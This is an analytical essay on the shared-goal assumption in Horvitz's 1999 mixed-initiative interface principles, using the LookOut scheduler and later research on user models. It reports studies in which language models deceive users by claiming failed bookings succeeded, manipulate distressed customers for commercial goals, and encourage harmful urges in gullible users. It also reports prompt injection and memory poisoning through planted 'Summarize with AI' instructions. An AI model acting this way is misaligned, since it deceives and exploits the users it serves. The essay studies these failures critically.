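# Shared-goal assumptions in the 1999 principles of mixed-initiative user interfaces

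## The twelve principles, the LookOut system and the assumption behind them

A mixed-initiative interface lets either the user or the software take the next step in a task. With an ordinary calendar program, the user has to open the calendar, find the day and type in the appointment. A mixed-initiative program might detect that an email proposes a meeting and open the calendar to the right day without being asked. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives designers twelve principles for this kind of software. Eric Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, presented the paper at CHI, a conference on human factors in computing. He illustrated the principles with LookOut, an experimental assistant program that added automated scheduling to Microsoft Outlook, an email and calendar program.

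Much of the paper is about the system's uncertainty over what the user wants. LookOut has to infer whether a user who opens a message wants to schedule anything, and Horvitz works out how it should behave given that the inference may be wrong. He takes for granted that the user's goals guide the system's choices, and that the system's only shortcoming is incomplete information about those goals. This is the shared-goal assumption. Where it is false, some of the twelve principles stop protecting the user while others work much as before, and it takes some care to tell which are which.

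### The dispute over software agents

In the 1990s interface researchers disagreed about how much a computer should do on its own. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated this before two conference audiences in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Ben Shneiderman, who headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, had coined the term direct manipulation in 1982 for interfaces in which users act on visible objects by pointing at them, work in quick, small, reversible steps, and see each result at once. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. Users narrowed the selection by dragging a slider for length or picking a category, and the program did not estimate their taste. The display changed within a tenth of a second, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained.

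Shneiderman wanted users to have control and to be able to predict what a command would do, mainly because he thought only such users would take responsibility for the outcome. He also trusted people to spot unexpected patterns by eye. In a similar display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, some odd lines looked like a bug but proved to be a batch of drug arrests in one county. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern.

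Pattie Maes, who directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, thought direct manipulation required too much of people. In a 1994 article, excerpted in an Elon University collection of predictions, she wrote that it "requires the user to initiate all tasks explicitly and to monitor all events" and would have to change if untrained users were to cope. She used "software agent" to mean a program that learns one person's habits and interests, takes initiative based on them, and keeps running while that person does something else. Her group's Kasbah agents traded second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell an agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months, then leave the haggling to it. Maes compared this to leaving a car with a mechanic, where she didn't mind giving up control over the details as long as the job got done.

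Maes and Shneiderman were closer in their views than their presentation as opponents suggested. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary and said that users must be able to bypass the agent when they want to. Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point, that adaptive algorithms may be useful below the surface of an interface if the surface stays predictable.

Shneiderman and Maes still disagreed about whether an agent could understand its user, and whether the user could understand and control the agent. Shneiderman gave the example of a colleague who used Shneiderman's autofocus camera at one of the debates. Almost all the photographs were blurred because the camera had focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself (for giving no instructions), the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer, though none of them had wanted blurred photographs. Maes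 said she had kept to applications in which a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. Both were concerned with agents' mistakes and hardly considered that an agent might work for somebody other than the user.

Horvitz called for a "creative integration" of direct manipulation and automated services, rather than a choice between them, in a companion essay of the same year, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*. Marti Hearst introduced that essay and two others in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues. She described the idea as a flexible strategy in which the human and the computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time.

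Horvitz began the CHI paper by listing the faults of earlier agents. They guessed badly at users' goals, took too little account of the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and acted at bad moments. Their designers had also given users too few chances to direct the automation or repair its results. The diagnosis is fair to the agents of the time, and a well-meaning but clumsy assistant might have every one of these faults.

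### The twelve principles

With Horvitz's numbering, and in plainer words than his, the principles ask designers to do the following.

1. Automate only where automation gives the user real value beyond what direct manipulation already offers.
2. Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, and have the system estimate them and reason with that uncertainty.
3. Take account of the user's attention in timing a service, and put it off if a later moment would distract less.
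4. Choose whether to act by weighing expected costs and benefits under uncertainty.
5. Have the system ask the user when an important uncertainty remains, allowing for the cost of a needless question.
6. Let the user start and stop the service directly and with little effort.
7. Keep the cost of wrong guesses low, for instance by letting an unanswered offer lapse and by making refusal easy.
8. Match the precision of the service to the certainty available: do less, but do it correctly.
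9. Let the user complete or refine what the system has produced.
10. Give the system manners that suit a benevolent assistant.
11. Keep a memory of recent interactions, so that the user can refer back to them naturally.
12. Let the system go on learning about the user's goals and needs by observation.

Some of the principles concern calculations inside the software (2, 3, 4), and others concern things the user does to it or to its output (6, 9). Horvitz had no reason to separate them, since both kinds served his purpose.

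### One message in LookOut

Suppose a colleague writes on Monday, "Could we meet tomorrow afternoon about the budget?", and the user opens the message on Tuesday morning. LookOut processes the header, subject and body. A text classifier trained on earlier messages then estimates the probability that the user, on reading this message, will want to look at the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz writes this as p(G|E), the probability of the goal G given the evidence E.

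LookOut then acts, asks the user or does nothing, depending on that number and on the benefits and drawbacks it assigns to each option.

If the probability is low, LookOut waits and the user carries on in Outlook uninterrupted. If the user does want help, they can start the service by clicking the LookOut icon, which is always present at the edge of the Windows screen.

When the probability is in the middle range, LookOut asks the user, in a way that depends on the mode the user has chosen. In the "social-agent" mode, an animated character appears and asks its question aloud, and the user can answer aloud with "yes", "sure" or "do it". If the user says "not now" or "go away", or closes the message, the character nods and disappears. If the user doesn't reply, the character waits, longer when the probability is higher, then makes an apologetic gesture and disappears.

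When the probability is high, LookOut opens the user's appointment book and fills in as many fields of an appointment as it can. It interprets dates relative to the day the colleague wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in a message written yesterday means today. When LookOut cannot settle on a day and time, it shows a wider span, perhaps the whole week, and the user completes the scheduling.

However the appointment was created, the user edits and saves it. Horvitz points out that even a wrong guess leaves the user at roughly the right place in the calendar, with less navigating to do than if LookOut had done nothing.

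This episode illustrates most of the principles. The icon is an example of principle 6, the lapsing question of 7, the week view of 8 and the editing of 9. LookOut also learns from the user (principle 12) by recording which messages led them to open the calendar. Principle 11 is the exception, because Horvitz describes no LookOut feature that lets the user refer back to a recent exchange.

LookOut also has a purely manual mode, in which it does nothing until the user clicks. The user can still have it put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would have acted in an automated mode, and can hover over the icon to read a summary of the intended action. Horvitz presents this as one configuration among several. He does not dwell on the fact that it lets a user observe the assistant's judgement for a month before allowing it to act.

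### Where the paper takes the goal as shared

The shared-goal assumption is implicit in Horvitz's wording, though he neither lists it among the twelve principles nor argues for it. His mixed-initiative approach is based on the idea that services and users may often "collaborate efficiently to achieve the user's goals", so both parties work toward goals that belong to the user.

The same premise appears in the decision rule behind principle 4. Horvitz writes that an agent should act on its own only when it believes that acting has "greater expected value than inaction for the user". The words "for the user" matter most here, because the same calculation could be made for another beneficiary. He then treats comparing the probability with the threshold as a way of deciding whether a service is in the user's best interest, which works if the values used to set the threshold were the user's.

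Under Principle 10, a system should have courtesies that match what people expect of "a benevolent assistant". Horvitz wanted LookOut to have the sensibility of an "intuitive, courteous butler", who makes a suggestion now and then and notices when the user is too busy to answer. None of the twelve principles covers how designers can make sure that an assistant with these manners is benevolent, or how a user could find out whether it is.

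Horvitz kept the premise, and if anything strengthened it, when he looked back on the field in 2007. He now modelled work between people and computers on joint activity, in which people work together towards a mutual goal. The goals now belonged to both partners, whereas in 1999 the software had served the user's goals. The central difficulty on this view is what psychologists call grounding, the process by which partners reach a common understanding of the situation, of one another's intentions, and of who will contribute what and when.

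The gravest failure Horvitz discussed in 2007 was the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people after mutual understanding between pilots and air traffic controllers broke down. Presumably everyone on the radio wanted the aircraft to leave safely, so mistakes can do harm even when people share a goal. Horvitz took such mistakes seriously and looked for the danger in misunderstanding.

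### Error and divergence

In this report, an *error* occurs when the system serves the user's goal but misjudges that goal or the right moment to act. *Divergence* occurs when something that conflicts with the user's goal wholly or partly guides the system's choices, whatever its source.

LookOut can illustrate both. If a friend writes "we must have lunch sometime" and LookOut rates the chance of scheduling as high, it makes an error by opening the calendar over a message that the user only wanted to read. Now suppose that Microsoft had paid the LookOut team a bonus for every calendar opened (nothing suggests that it did), and that the team had lowered the threshold to earn more. The calendar opens over the same message, but this time it does so even though, by LookOut's own estimate, the interruption probably does the user more harm than good.

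A user can't tell from the screen whether the system has made an honest mistake or is acting on a bonus for opening calendars. Brown and Duguid describe the same problem with a real service in *The Social Life of Information*. Amazon, the online bookseller, offered a search program for out-of-print books and promised that it would recommend the cheapest copy, but customers complained that it often recommended a more expensive one. "Is this an inept or a corrupt agent?", Brown and Duguid asked, and could a customer tell? A long record of the system's behaviour might help, because honest mistakes should include both offers made too eagerly and offers made too late, whereas a bonus for opening calendars always favours opening them. But a badly calibrated classifier can also lean one way, so a one-sided record is grounds for suspicion, not proof.

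Error and divergence need different remedies. More observation, a better classifier or a well-placed question will reduce error, and most of the twelve principles are remedies of this type. Under divergence, a better estimate of what the user wants does not address the cause. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), which applies the legal duty of loyalty to AI developers, similarly argues that correcting behaviour may improve the outputs while the developer still has the conflicting interest and makes every later decision under its influence.

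Interests can diverge without harming the user every time. The bonus-driven LookOut sometimes opens the calendar for users who wanted it open, and those users lose nothing. Some commercial interests also align with the user's. If Microsoft had gained only when the user did, the same threshold would have been best for both. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* makes the same distinction: a developer that trains on signals that track the user's benefit has no conflict, but a conflict arises wherever engagement (how much people use the product) diverges from the user's welfare.

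The oldest and plainest source of divergence is the provider's own interest. American Airlines ran a reservation system that was supposed to find all available flights but, Brown and Duguid recall, favoured American's own. It still found flights, and presumably most travellers got where they were going, which is why the definition includes "partly". *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve large language models, the kind of system behind present-day chat assistants. It reports that one short instruction from the user, about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words), removed the pull towards sponsored products in every model tested. It identifies harmful sponsored products as the exception that matters for policy. The main result is encouraging, but users must suspect a sponsor before they would think to add the instruction.

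A system's goals can also diverge from the user's without anyone intending it, because the system learned its objective imperfectly in training. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters tend to reward agreement, so the model learns to affirm the user's view, which is known as sycophancy. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* treats this as separate from the business model, since it arises wherever developers use the method. The model is therefore more likely to call a plan sound, even when the user wants an accurate assessment.

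Finally, third parties can turn an assistant away from the user's goals. LookOut read email written by other people. A sender who filled an advertisement with dates and invitations could have raised the estimated probability of a scheduling goal, leaving the user with an unwanted calendar window to close. The potential harm grows with what the assistant can do. If it takes instructions in ordinary language and also reads messages from strangers, a sentence in one of those messages may redirect it, perhaps to forward the user's other mail. Engineers call this prompt injection.

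### The objection from anachronism

It may seem unfair to criticise a 1999 paper for assuming that its system shared the user's goals. LookOut was a modest program, with a text classifier that began with about 1,000 example messages, a few numbers for the value of each outcome, and a rule for comparing them. It had no goals of its own that could give it a reason to open a calendar. The pressing problem with agents at the time was that they were inept and annoying, and Horvitz addressed it more rigorously than most. On this view, the criticism credits LookOut with goals and then faults Horvitz for not examining them.

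This is partly right, because nobody needed to ask what goals LookOut had. But the principles are instructions for engineers who build such systems, and a rule like "act only if the user is better off on balance" requires someone to decide what counts as better off. In LookOut, the design team did this by setting default values for the outcomes, though users could enter their own. The premise in 1999 was therefore about people, namely that the designer serves the user. That premise could have been false for a program as simple as LookOut, or a much simpler one. The definition of divergence depends only on what guides a system's choices, so a biased reservation system meets it without having a mind.

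At least some critics of agents saw this possibility at the time, though the interface debate was mostly about something else. Lanier's mid-1990s essay *Agents of Alienation* predicted that once people see the world through agents, advertising will become "the art of controlling agents, through bribing, hacking, whatever". He listed this among the merely practical problems and was angrier that people make themselves stupid to make agents look clever. Brown and Duguid, writing within a year or so of Horvitz, asked who really controls an agent, "you, the designer, or the person feeding it information", and how anyone would know that it had not become a double agent. Their examples included Amazon's book endorsements, some of which publishers had paid for.

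The premise has since gained a second part. When a developer trains a system instead of writing out its rules, the developer must have good intentions, and training must also produce what the developer intended. Sycophancy is a case in which it did not. LookOut's classifier learned how likely a user was to want the calendar, but a designer or user could still read and change the values of acting and not acting. A language model trained as a whole on ratings has no setting that shows the value of interrupting someone who did not ask for help. An engineer who applies principle 4 to such a system may be unable to see the most important terms in the calculation.

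The charge is weak as a criticism of Horvitz's foresight, but stronger against anyone who applies the twelve principles to a different kind of system and expects them to protect the user as they did in LookOut.

### Who supplies, who carries out, who checks

When the system's goals differ from the user's, how much a principle protects the user depends on who supplies its inputs, who carries it out, and who can check that it has worked.

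Inputs come first because a system can follow a principle exactly and still reach a bad result if its inputs are bad. To decide whether to act, LookOut needs a probability, which the classifier supplies, and the values of the outcomes, which the designers set unless the user replaces them. If either input is biased towards acting, the decision will be too, even if LookOut follows every step of the procedure correctly.

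Two features that look alike can differ in how the user's instruction is carried out. When the user tells the animated character to go away, LookOut has to process the words and remove the character, so the instruction is a request that takes effect only if the system complies. Ending LookOut's process through the operating system is an external control, because it works without LookOut's cooperation, provided the operating system is sound. The user ordinarily sees the same result either way, and under the shared-goal assumption it matters little which one a designer provides.

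Checking is harder to define because it comes in degrees. A user can see that a proposed appointment is set for Thursday when the colleague wrote Tuesday. The red check mark lets a user compare what LookOut would have done with what they would have wanted, but it shows much less about why LookOut would have done it. Some things never appear on the screen, such as a meeting that an assistant never offered to schedule.

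The answers give each principle one of three verdicts. A principle is *independent* if it protects the user whatever the system's goal. It is *conditional* if it protects the user so long as some condition holds, such as the stop control being external or the user being able to see everything the system has changed. One must be able to state the condition and, preferably, test it. A principle is *dependent* if it protects the user only when the system shares the user's goal. A dependent principle may still be excellent. Better timing makes an assistant more useful when it shares the user's goal, and most of the work that went into LookOut was of this sort. But a dependent principle doesn't protect the user from an assistant with a different goal, and it may make that assistant more effective.

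A verdict can also depend on where the divergence comes from. A stranger who plants an instruction in an email controls only one of the assistant's inputs, so the user can still rely on Outlook to show what is really in the calendar. A company that makes both the assistant and the calendar controls the inputs, the execution and the display where the user would check them. If the divergence comes from that company's interest, a condition such as "the user can see what changed" has to depend on something the company does not run.

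## Inferring, remembering and learning what the user wants

Before LookOut can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, it needs p(G|E), its estimate of the probability that the user wants the calendar. Principles 2, 11 and 12, on uncertainty, memory and learning by observation, concern how a system forms and improves such estimates. A system that follows them builds a user model, which is its stored or computed estimate of what the user wants, knows and attends to.

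### How LookOut computes the probability

Horvitz treated the problem as separating messages on which the user will want to see the calendar or schedule something from all other messages. To learn the difference, his team trained a linear support vector machine on about 1,000 labeled messages, 500 of each kind.

The program turns each message into a list of numbers, one for each feature it looks for. A feature might be a word, such as "lunch", or a phrase typical of scheduling, such as "sometime next week". Training gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature suggests that the user wants the calendar and negative if it suggests the opposite. The program scores a new message by adding up the weights of the features it finds.

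In geometric terms, each message is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the weights define a flat boundary between the two piles. Many boundaries might separate the training messages, and a support vector machine picks the one with the widest gap to the nearest messages on either side, so that a new message slightly unlike the old ones is less likely to land on the wrong side. The further a message lies from the boundary on the calendar side, the higher the probability LookOut assigns to the scheduling goal. "Could we meet tomorrow afternoon about the budget?" would presumably lie far into that side.

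Half the training messages concerned the calendar, but the share is surely smaller in most inboxes. Unless the designers correct for this, the estimates will be too high and LookOut will offer help too often, by mistake rather than by design.

LookOut keeps collecting examples after installation. If the user opens the calendar or a scheduling window within a set time after reading a message, LookOut saves that message as relevant. It saves others as irrelevant. The user can set a schedule on which the program retrains itself from these examples. LookOut can therefore adapt to a user whose colleagues write "sync" where others write "meet", without the user having to specify this. But these labels only approximate what the user wanted, because people also open calendars for unrelated reasons, and some put off scheduling until the evening.

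### From one goal to a whole person

LookOut estimated one goal inside one program. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) describe a system that estimates almost anything about a person from what appears on their screen. They also built an assistant on top of it, Gumbo, which uses a version of Horvitz's 1999 rule to decide when to interrupt.

When the user clicks or types, the system takes a screenshot, and a model that can read images describes it in text. A language model then writes statements about the user, each with a reason and a confidence score. After a wedding invitation appears on the screen, it might record that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, with a confidence of 1.0, and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4. The system searches its earlier statements for related ones and revises them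 as evidence comes in. When it detected for a second time that one of the researchers was looking up ice cream recipes while writing, it changed "periodically views" to "regularly distracted by" and raised its confidence from 6 to 10 on a ten-point scale. Each statement also has a decay rate, because "is debugging a memory leak" becomes outdated sooner than "is a Ph.D. student". A filter tries to block whatever the user would not expect the system to keep, such as bank credentials.

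The language model produces the confidence score when prompted, so the score needs testing. In the email study, 18 people let the system process their last 200 emails and then marked a sample of its statements as true or false. On average, 76.15% of the statements were true, and all of those with the highest confidence were true. Simplified versions without the search or revision steps were about as accurate (between 73% and 75%). Shaikh and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is too easy a test, since a system can score well by listing obvious facts. The full version did much better on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, where zero is perfect. It scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that revised its statements without searching for related ones.

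Five people then ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days, and on the first day it stayed silent while it gathered material. This time 79% of the sampled statements were true, and the Brier score was 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues call that calibrated, which seems generous, because a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.5 would score a better 0.25. They report that the errors came from too little confidence in true statements, which is safer than overconfidence when an assistant is deciding whether to interrupt someone. Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions as strong or excellent, and two wanted to keep it. All five knew the researchers or knew someone who did, and one told them, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing."

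Gumbo, the newer system, has a page that lists its statements about the user in plain English and lets the user edit, delete or add to them. Users can therefore check what the system has inferred, whereas they could not have learned much by reading the weights of LookOut's word features. However, Gumbo can infer a deleted statement again from later screenshots, and some participants forgot after a day or so that it was monitoring them.

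### An accurate estimate serves either aim

One participant confirmed as true a statement that he or she was unhappy at work. A helpful assistant might use this to keep job advertisements from a good employer out of the spam folder. An assistant working for a company that sells expensive retraining courses might use it to choose which evening to mention them. Both assistants would have the same entry, with the same confidence, and would score equally well in a test of accuracy, because such a test checks whether the statement is true of the person and not how the assistant uses it.

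Researchers who favour detailed user models acknowledge the risks. Shaikh and colleagues name persuasion, advertising and surveillance, and strongly recommend running the model on the user's own computer or on infrastructure the user controls. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each individual wants, but concedes that such a system could manipulate that person and might, over time, shift their preferences towards its own ends.

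*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that language models will use the same disclosure for or against a customer, depending on the models' instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations, each with two options. They first asked each model many times which option it would recommend without a commercial goal, and kept only the situations in which it recommended one option clearly more often. Then they told it to get the customer to take the other. In one case, an airline customer who says that money is very tight has to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

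This design comes close to isolating the shared-goal assumption because only the goal changes, while the model, the customer and the disclosure stay the same. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option they had been told to. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed that option rose from 13.9% with no goal to 54.1% with an openly stated goal.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the models exploited what customers told them by comparing each disclosure with a matched opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". They measured the share of replies that used the customer's situation as leverage. In the open-source models, the commercial goal raised that share by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for customers with plenty, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress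 or money trouble in this way. When a customer was short of money, the models typically presented the cost as a saving or an investment.

Two results go the other way. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the assigned option in at most about 2% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in nearly a third, but it used customers' money worries as leverage less often than their financial comfort, and it advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Both models had received the same disclosures as the rest, so the difference presumably came from how their developer built or trained them. A more accurate user model would not have produced it.

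The customers were synthetic and each exchange was a single message and reply, so the experiment measured what assistants write but not whether people comply. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Sabour and others, in which human participants took advice from language models with hidden objectives. The odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet the participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Customers will also find it hard to tell whether an operator's goal lies behind a recommendation. When the instructions told the assistant to conceal its goal, two human readers judged this correctly for 56% and 66% of a small sample of replies, not far above guessing.

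### What the system is uncertain about

Under Principle 2, a system should take account of its own uncertainty as well as be accurate. Taking account of uncertainty might be enough to make the system cautious, because the chance of being wrong about the user is a reason to ask, to wait, or to leave the decision to the user.

LookOut's goal is to open the calendar when the user wants it, but the system is uncertain whether the user does. Asking the user works because the answer determines which action best meets that goal.

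In the imaginary LookOut, the makers earn a bonus for every calendar opened. The program has the same classifier as the real one, and its estimate of what the user wants is just as uncertain. But the makers earn the bonus whether or not the user wanted the calendar opened, so if only the bonus counts, learning what the user wants would not change what the program does. A salesman can also be very unsure what a customer can afford and ask many questions about it, then use the answers to help set the price.

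In an intermediate case, the makers earn the bonus only when the user saves an appointment. People mostly save appointments they want, so the program now has a reason to hold back when the probability that the user wants one is low, and users get some of the protection that Horvitz intended. But the program needs to estimate whether the user will accept the offer. This is nearly the same as whether the user wants an appointment when the user is confident and has time to spare, but the two can differ widely when the user is tired or compliant. The program earns more for its makers by finding the users and moments for which they differ.

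### When learning corrupts its own evidence

A system that learns from behaviour can confuse what users want with what they go along with, even if its makers are honest. Suppose 100 messages arrive and 20 merit scheduling. LookOut prompts the user on 40, including all 20 that merit it. The user accepts the 20 useful offers and also gives in on 5 of the needless ones, perhaps because agreeing seemed quicker than explaining. LookOut counts a message as relevant if the calendar is opened, so it records 25 relevant messages. Five of those labels are false, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the others.

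What happens next depends on how readily the system prompts the user. Suppose the classifier learns to recognise the kind of message that led to the 20 needless prompts. In its records, 5 of 20 such messages, or 25%, led the user to the calendar.

- If the system prompts only when the probability exceeds 40%, it will stop prompting on these messages. Left alone, the user never opens the calendar for them, and new records pull the estimate down towards zero. The error corrects itself.
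- If the system prompts whenever the probability exceeds 20%, it will carry on. The user keeps giving in a quarter of the time, and the estimate stays at 25%.

An auditor who compared the second system's predictions with its records would find the predictions perfectly calibrated, even though the user did not want the calendar for any of these messages. A system that prompts too readily, whether because a designer misjudged or because the provider profits, therefore produces evidence that appears to justify its prompts.

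LookOut also learns how long a user likes to spend on a message before help arrives. For this it stores only cases in which the user started the service, so its automatic actions are left out. Horvitz states no such limit for the labels that mark messages as relevant. If they also counted times when LookOut opened the calendar itself, every automatic action would confirm the guess that led to it. Horvitz describes LookOut as "watching the user working with email," which suggests that he meant the user's own actions, but those would include a "yes" to the animated character.

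Designers can easily fix this by learning only from calendars that the user opened unprompted, or by withholding prompts on a random share of messages and seeing what the user does. LookOut's manual mode already provides this kind of evidence. But the fix leaves fewer examples, and it misses the appointments that a user would have forgotten without a prompt, which are the ones where an assistant is most valuable. It also requires designers to want labels that prompts haven't influenced. A provider that gains from needless prompts has no reason to collect such labels, and a user can't tell which labels the system keeps.

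### Training on approval

LookOut had few ways of winning a user's agreement, but a language model can say almost anything. If its developer trains it on users' reactions, it may learn which words get the reaction that training rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, training made the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely.

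In one setting, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges such as drug use, and some approved when it encouraged those urges. Williams and colleagues reduced the share of such users to 2%, and the users' background information described them as gullible or over-dependent. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else proper advice. It still did this when the descriptions did not state that the users were gullible. The researchers point out that a model can get the maximum reward only by treating the two groups differently, since each rewards different replies.

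In another setting, users asked for a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking at all. Mixing in established safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who relied on those tests would have overestimated how much safer the model had become.

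No real people took part, and the researchers designed the settings so that bad behaviour would be rewarded, so the experiment can't establish how often commercial training produces manipulation. It is relevant to principle 12 because the system followed the principle as written. It continued to learn about its users, and it correctly learned which of them would approve of harmful advice.

Later work on a chatbot in production found that users' approval is a poor training target for more ordinary reasons. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs up or go on chatting. Their predictions agreed fairly well with the developers' main measure of quality. But users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and seldom gave one to a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured long answers over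 questions. An assistant trained on it would have learned to ask fewer questions when unsure, against Horvitz's advice in principle 5. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using the predictions as a direct target and kept them as one of several scores for ranking replies. These problems with flattery and shortcuts are much milder than the targeting of vulnerable people, but they arose with real users.

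Outsiders can also influence a system through what it learns. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), users with no special access need only a small amount of malicious feedback to make a model give other people false information.

### Whose memory is it?

In principle 11, Horvitz had short-term memory in mind. A user who has just made an appointment should be able to say "move it to Friday" and have the system move that appointment. He described these short-term experiences as "shared", and a user who also remembers the last five minutes will notice if the system's record of them is wrong.

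Present-day assistants store facts and instructions for months but aren't yet very good at using them. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants remember how people like to be helped, for example whether they want to confirm an action first. Four simulated users with realistic habits went through 99 sessions covering four months. Assistants without any memory chose the preferred way of helping 49.6% of the time, against about 45% for random choice. Those that kept notes in a text file and read all of it reached 59.2%. Three systems that searched a larger store for relevant passages did no better than the assistants without memory. The text file also led assistants to apply preferences from private life to work, and the reverse.

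Li and colleagues also gave the assistants the correct preference directly. The assistants then nearly always selected the right setting, but their replies often did not follow it. For the five hardest settings, which included short answers and unexplained reasoning, only 59% of replies followed the preference well. An assistant may therefore fail to follow an instruction that a user writes into its memory, even when the system has no competing goal.

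Other people can write into the memory too. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were planting promotional instructions there through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Such a button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for the summary the visitor expects, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. In 60 days of links seen in email traffic, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real companies, in fields including health, finance and law. Some used ready-made tools whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

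Microsoft did not measure how many of these attempts changed a recommendation. Success varied between assistants and over time, and researchers could no longer reproduce some behaviours that people had reported earlier. The method is still instructive because it directly attacks the assistant's model of the user. An assistant that accepts the entry treats it as the user's own preference, so it may recommend the company that wrote the entry while trying to serve the user's recorded goals.

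The same thing can happen without a deliberate attack on the memory. In the email study by Shaikh and colleagues, one participant found that the system had taken a false statement about their interests from a phishing message and recorded it with fairly high confidence. Unlike an unwanted calendar window, a false entry in a lasting memory can affect advice on subjects with no visible connection to the original message.

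Most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, and Microsoft advises people to do so from time to time. This is a safeguard against planted entries, since the provider runs the list and has no reason to conceal a stranger's advertisement from the user. But someone who clicked a button weeks ago has to suspect a problem, know where the list is, and recognise that they never asked for an entry naming a reputable company. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a doubtful recommendation, which is a weaker safeguard because the explanation comes from the system whose memory is in doubt.

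### Verdicts on principles 2, 11 and 12

Principle 2, which calls for considering uncertainty about a user's goals, depends on the shared-goal assumption. Reasoning about this uncertainty restrains a system to the extent that the system pursues the user's goal. An assistant with a different aim can also follow the principle, and will then be better at choosing which users to approach.

The memory described in Principle 11 protects the user as long as the user can see every entry that influences the assistant, with its date and source, and deleting an entry ends its influence. One can test this by planting a harmless entry through a web link, checking that it appears in the list, and asking the assistant the same question before and after deleting it. This test is informative about tampering by strangers. If the provider has interests that conflict with the user's, the list has to come from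 software the provider doesn't control, because the provider could keep a fuller record than the one it displays.

Principle 12 depends on the assumption of a shared goal. It is the riskiest of the three because learning can introduce an unintended divergence between the system's goal and the user's, as it did in the simulated therapy sessions. Learning only from actions that the user began would keep the labels reliable, but it would also give a system with a different goal a more accurate picture of the person it is working on.

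## Weighing the costs and benefits of acting

What the system should do depends on how good or bad each outcome would be, as well as on what the user probably wants. If LookOut estimates a 40% chance that the user wants the calendar, opening it may be sensible or annoying, depending on how bad a missed opportunity is compared with a needless window. Under Principle 4, designers should make this comparison explicitly. Under Principle 1, they should make a broader one, between having the automation and doing the task by hand. Both comparisons require someone to supply figures for how good each outcome is.

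### Four utilities and a threshold

Horvitz considers one action and one goal at a time. The user either has the goal (G) or does not (¬G), and the system either acts (A) or does not (¬A). He assigns each of the four outcomes a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome is. He gives no utilities for LookOut, so the ones in this table are made up.

| | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
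|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens it | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0.2 |
| LookOut does nothing | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.8 |

Doing nothing for a user who wants the calendar still scores 0.4, because that user can open it by hand.

LookOut can't know which column it is in, so it weights each outcome by its probability. With p short for p(G|E), the expected utilities are:

- acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)
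- not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Only the differences within each column matter. Let g be the user's gain from a wanted action, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and let l be the user's loss from an unwanted one, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Acting is better whenever p × g is greater than (1 − p) × l. Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p* = l / (l + g)

In the table g and l are both 0.6, so p* is 0.5, and LookOut should open the calendar when it thinks the user more likely than not to want it. Horvitz finds the same point on a graph. He plots the two expected utilities against p as straight lines, and they cross at p*. (He also draws a line for asking the user first, which splits the single threshold into two.)

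The threshold depends only on the ratio of l to g. Setting it at 0.8 means treating a needless calendar as four times as bad as a missing one. As Horvitz points out, anyone who picks a threshold directly is therefore making a judgment about the utilities, even if they never write them down.

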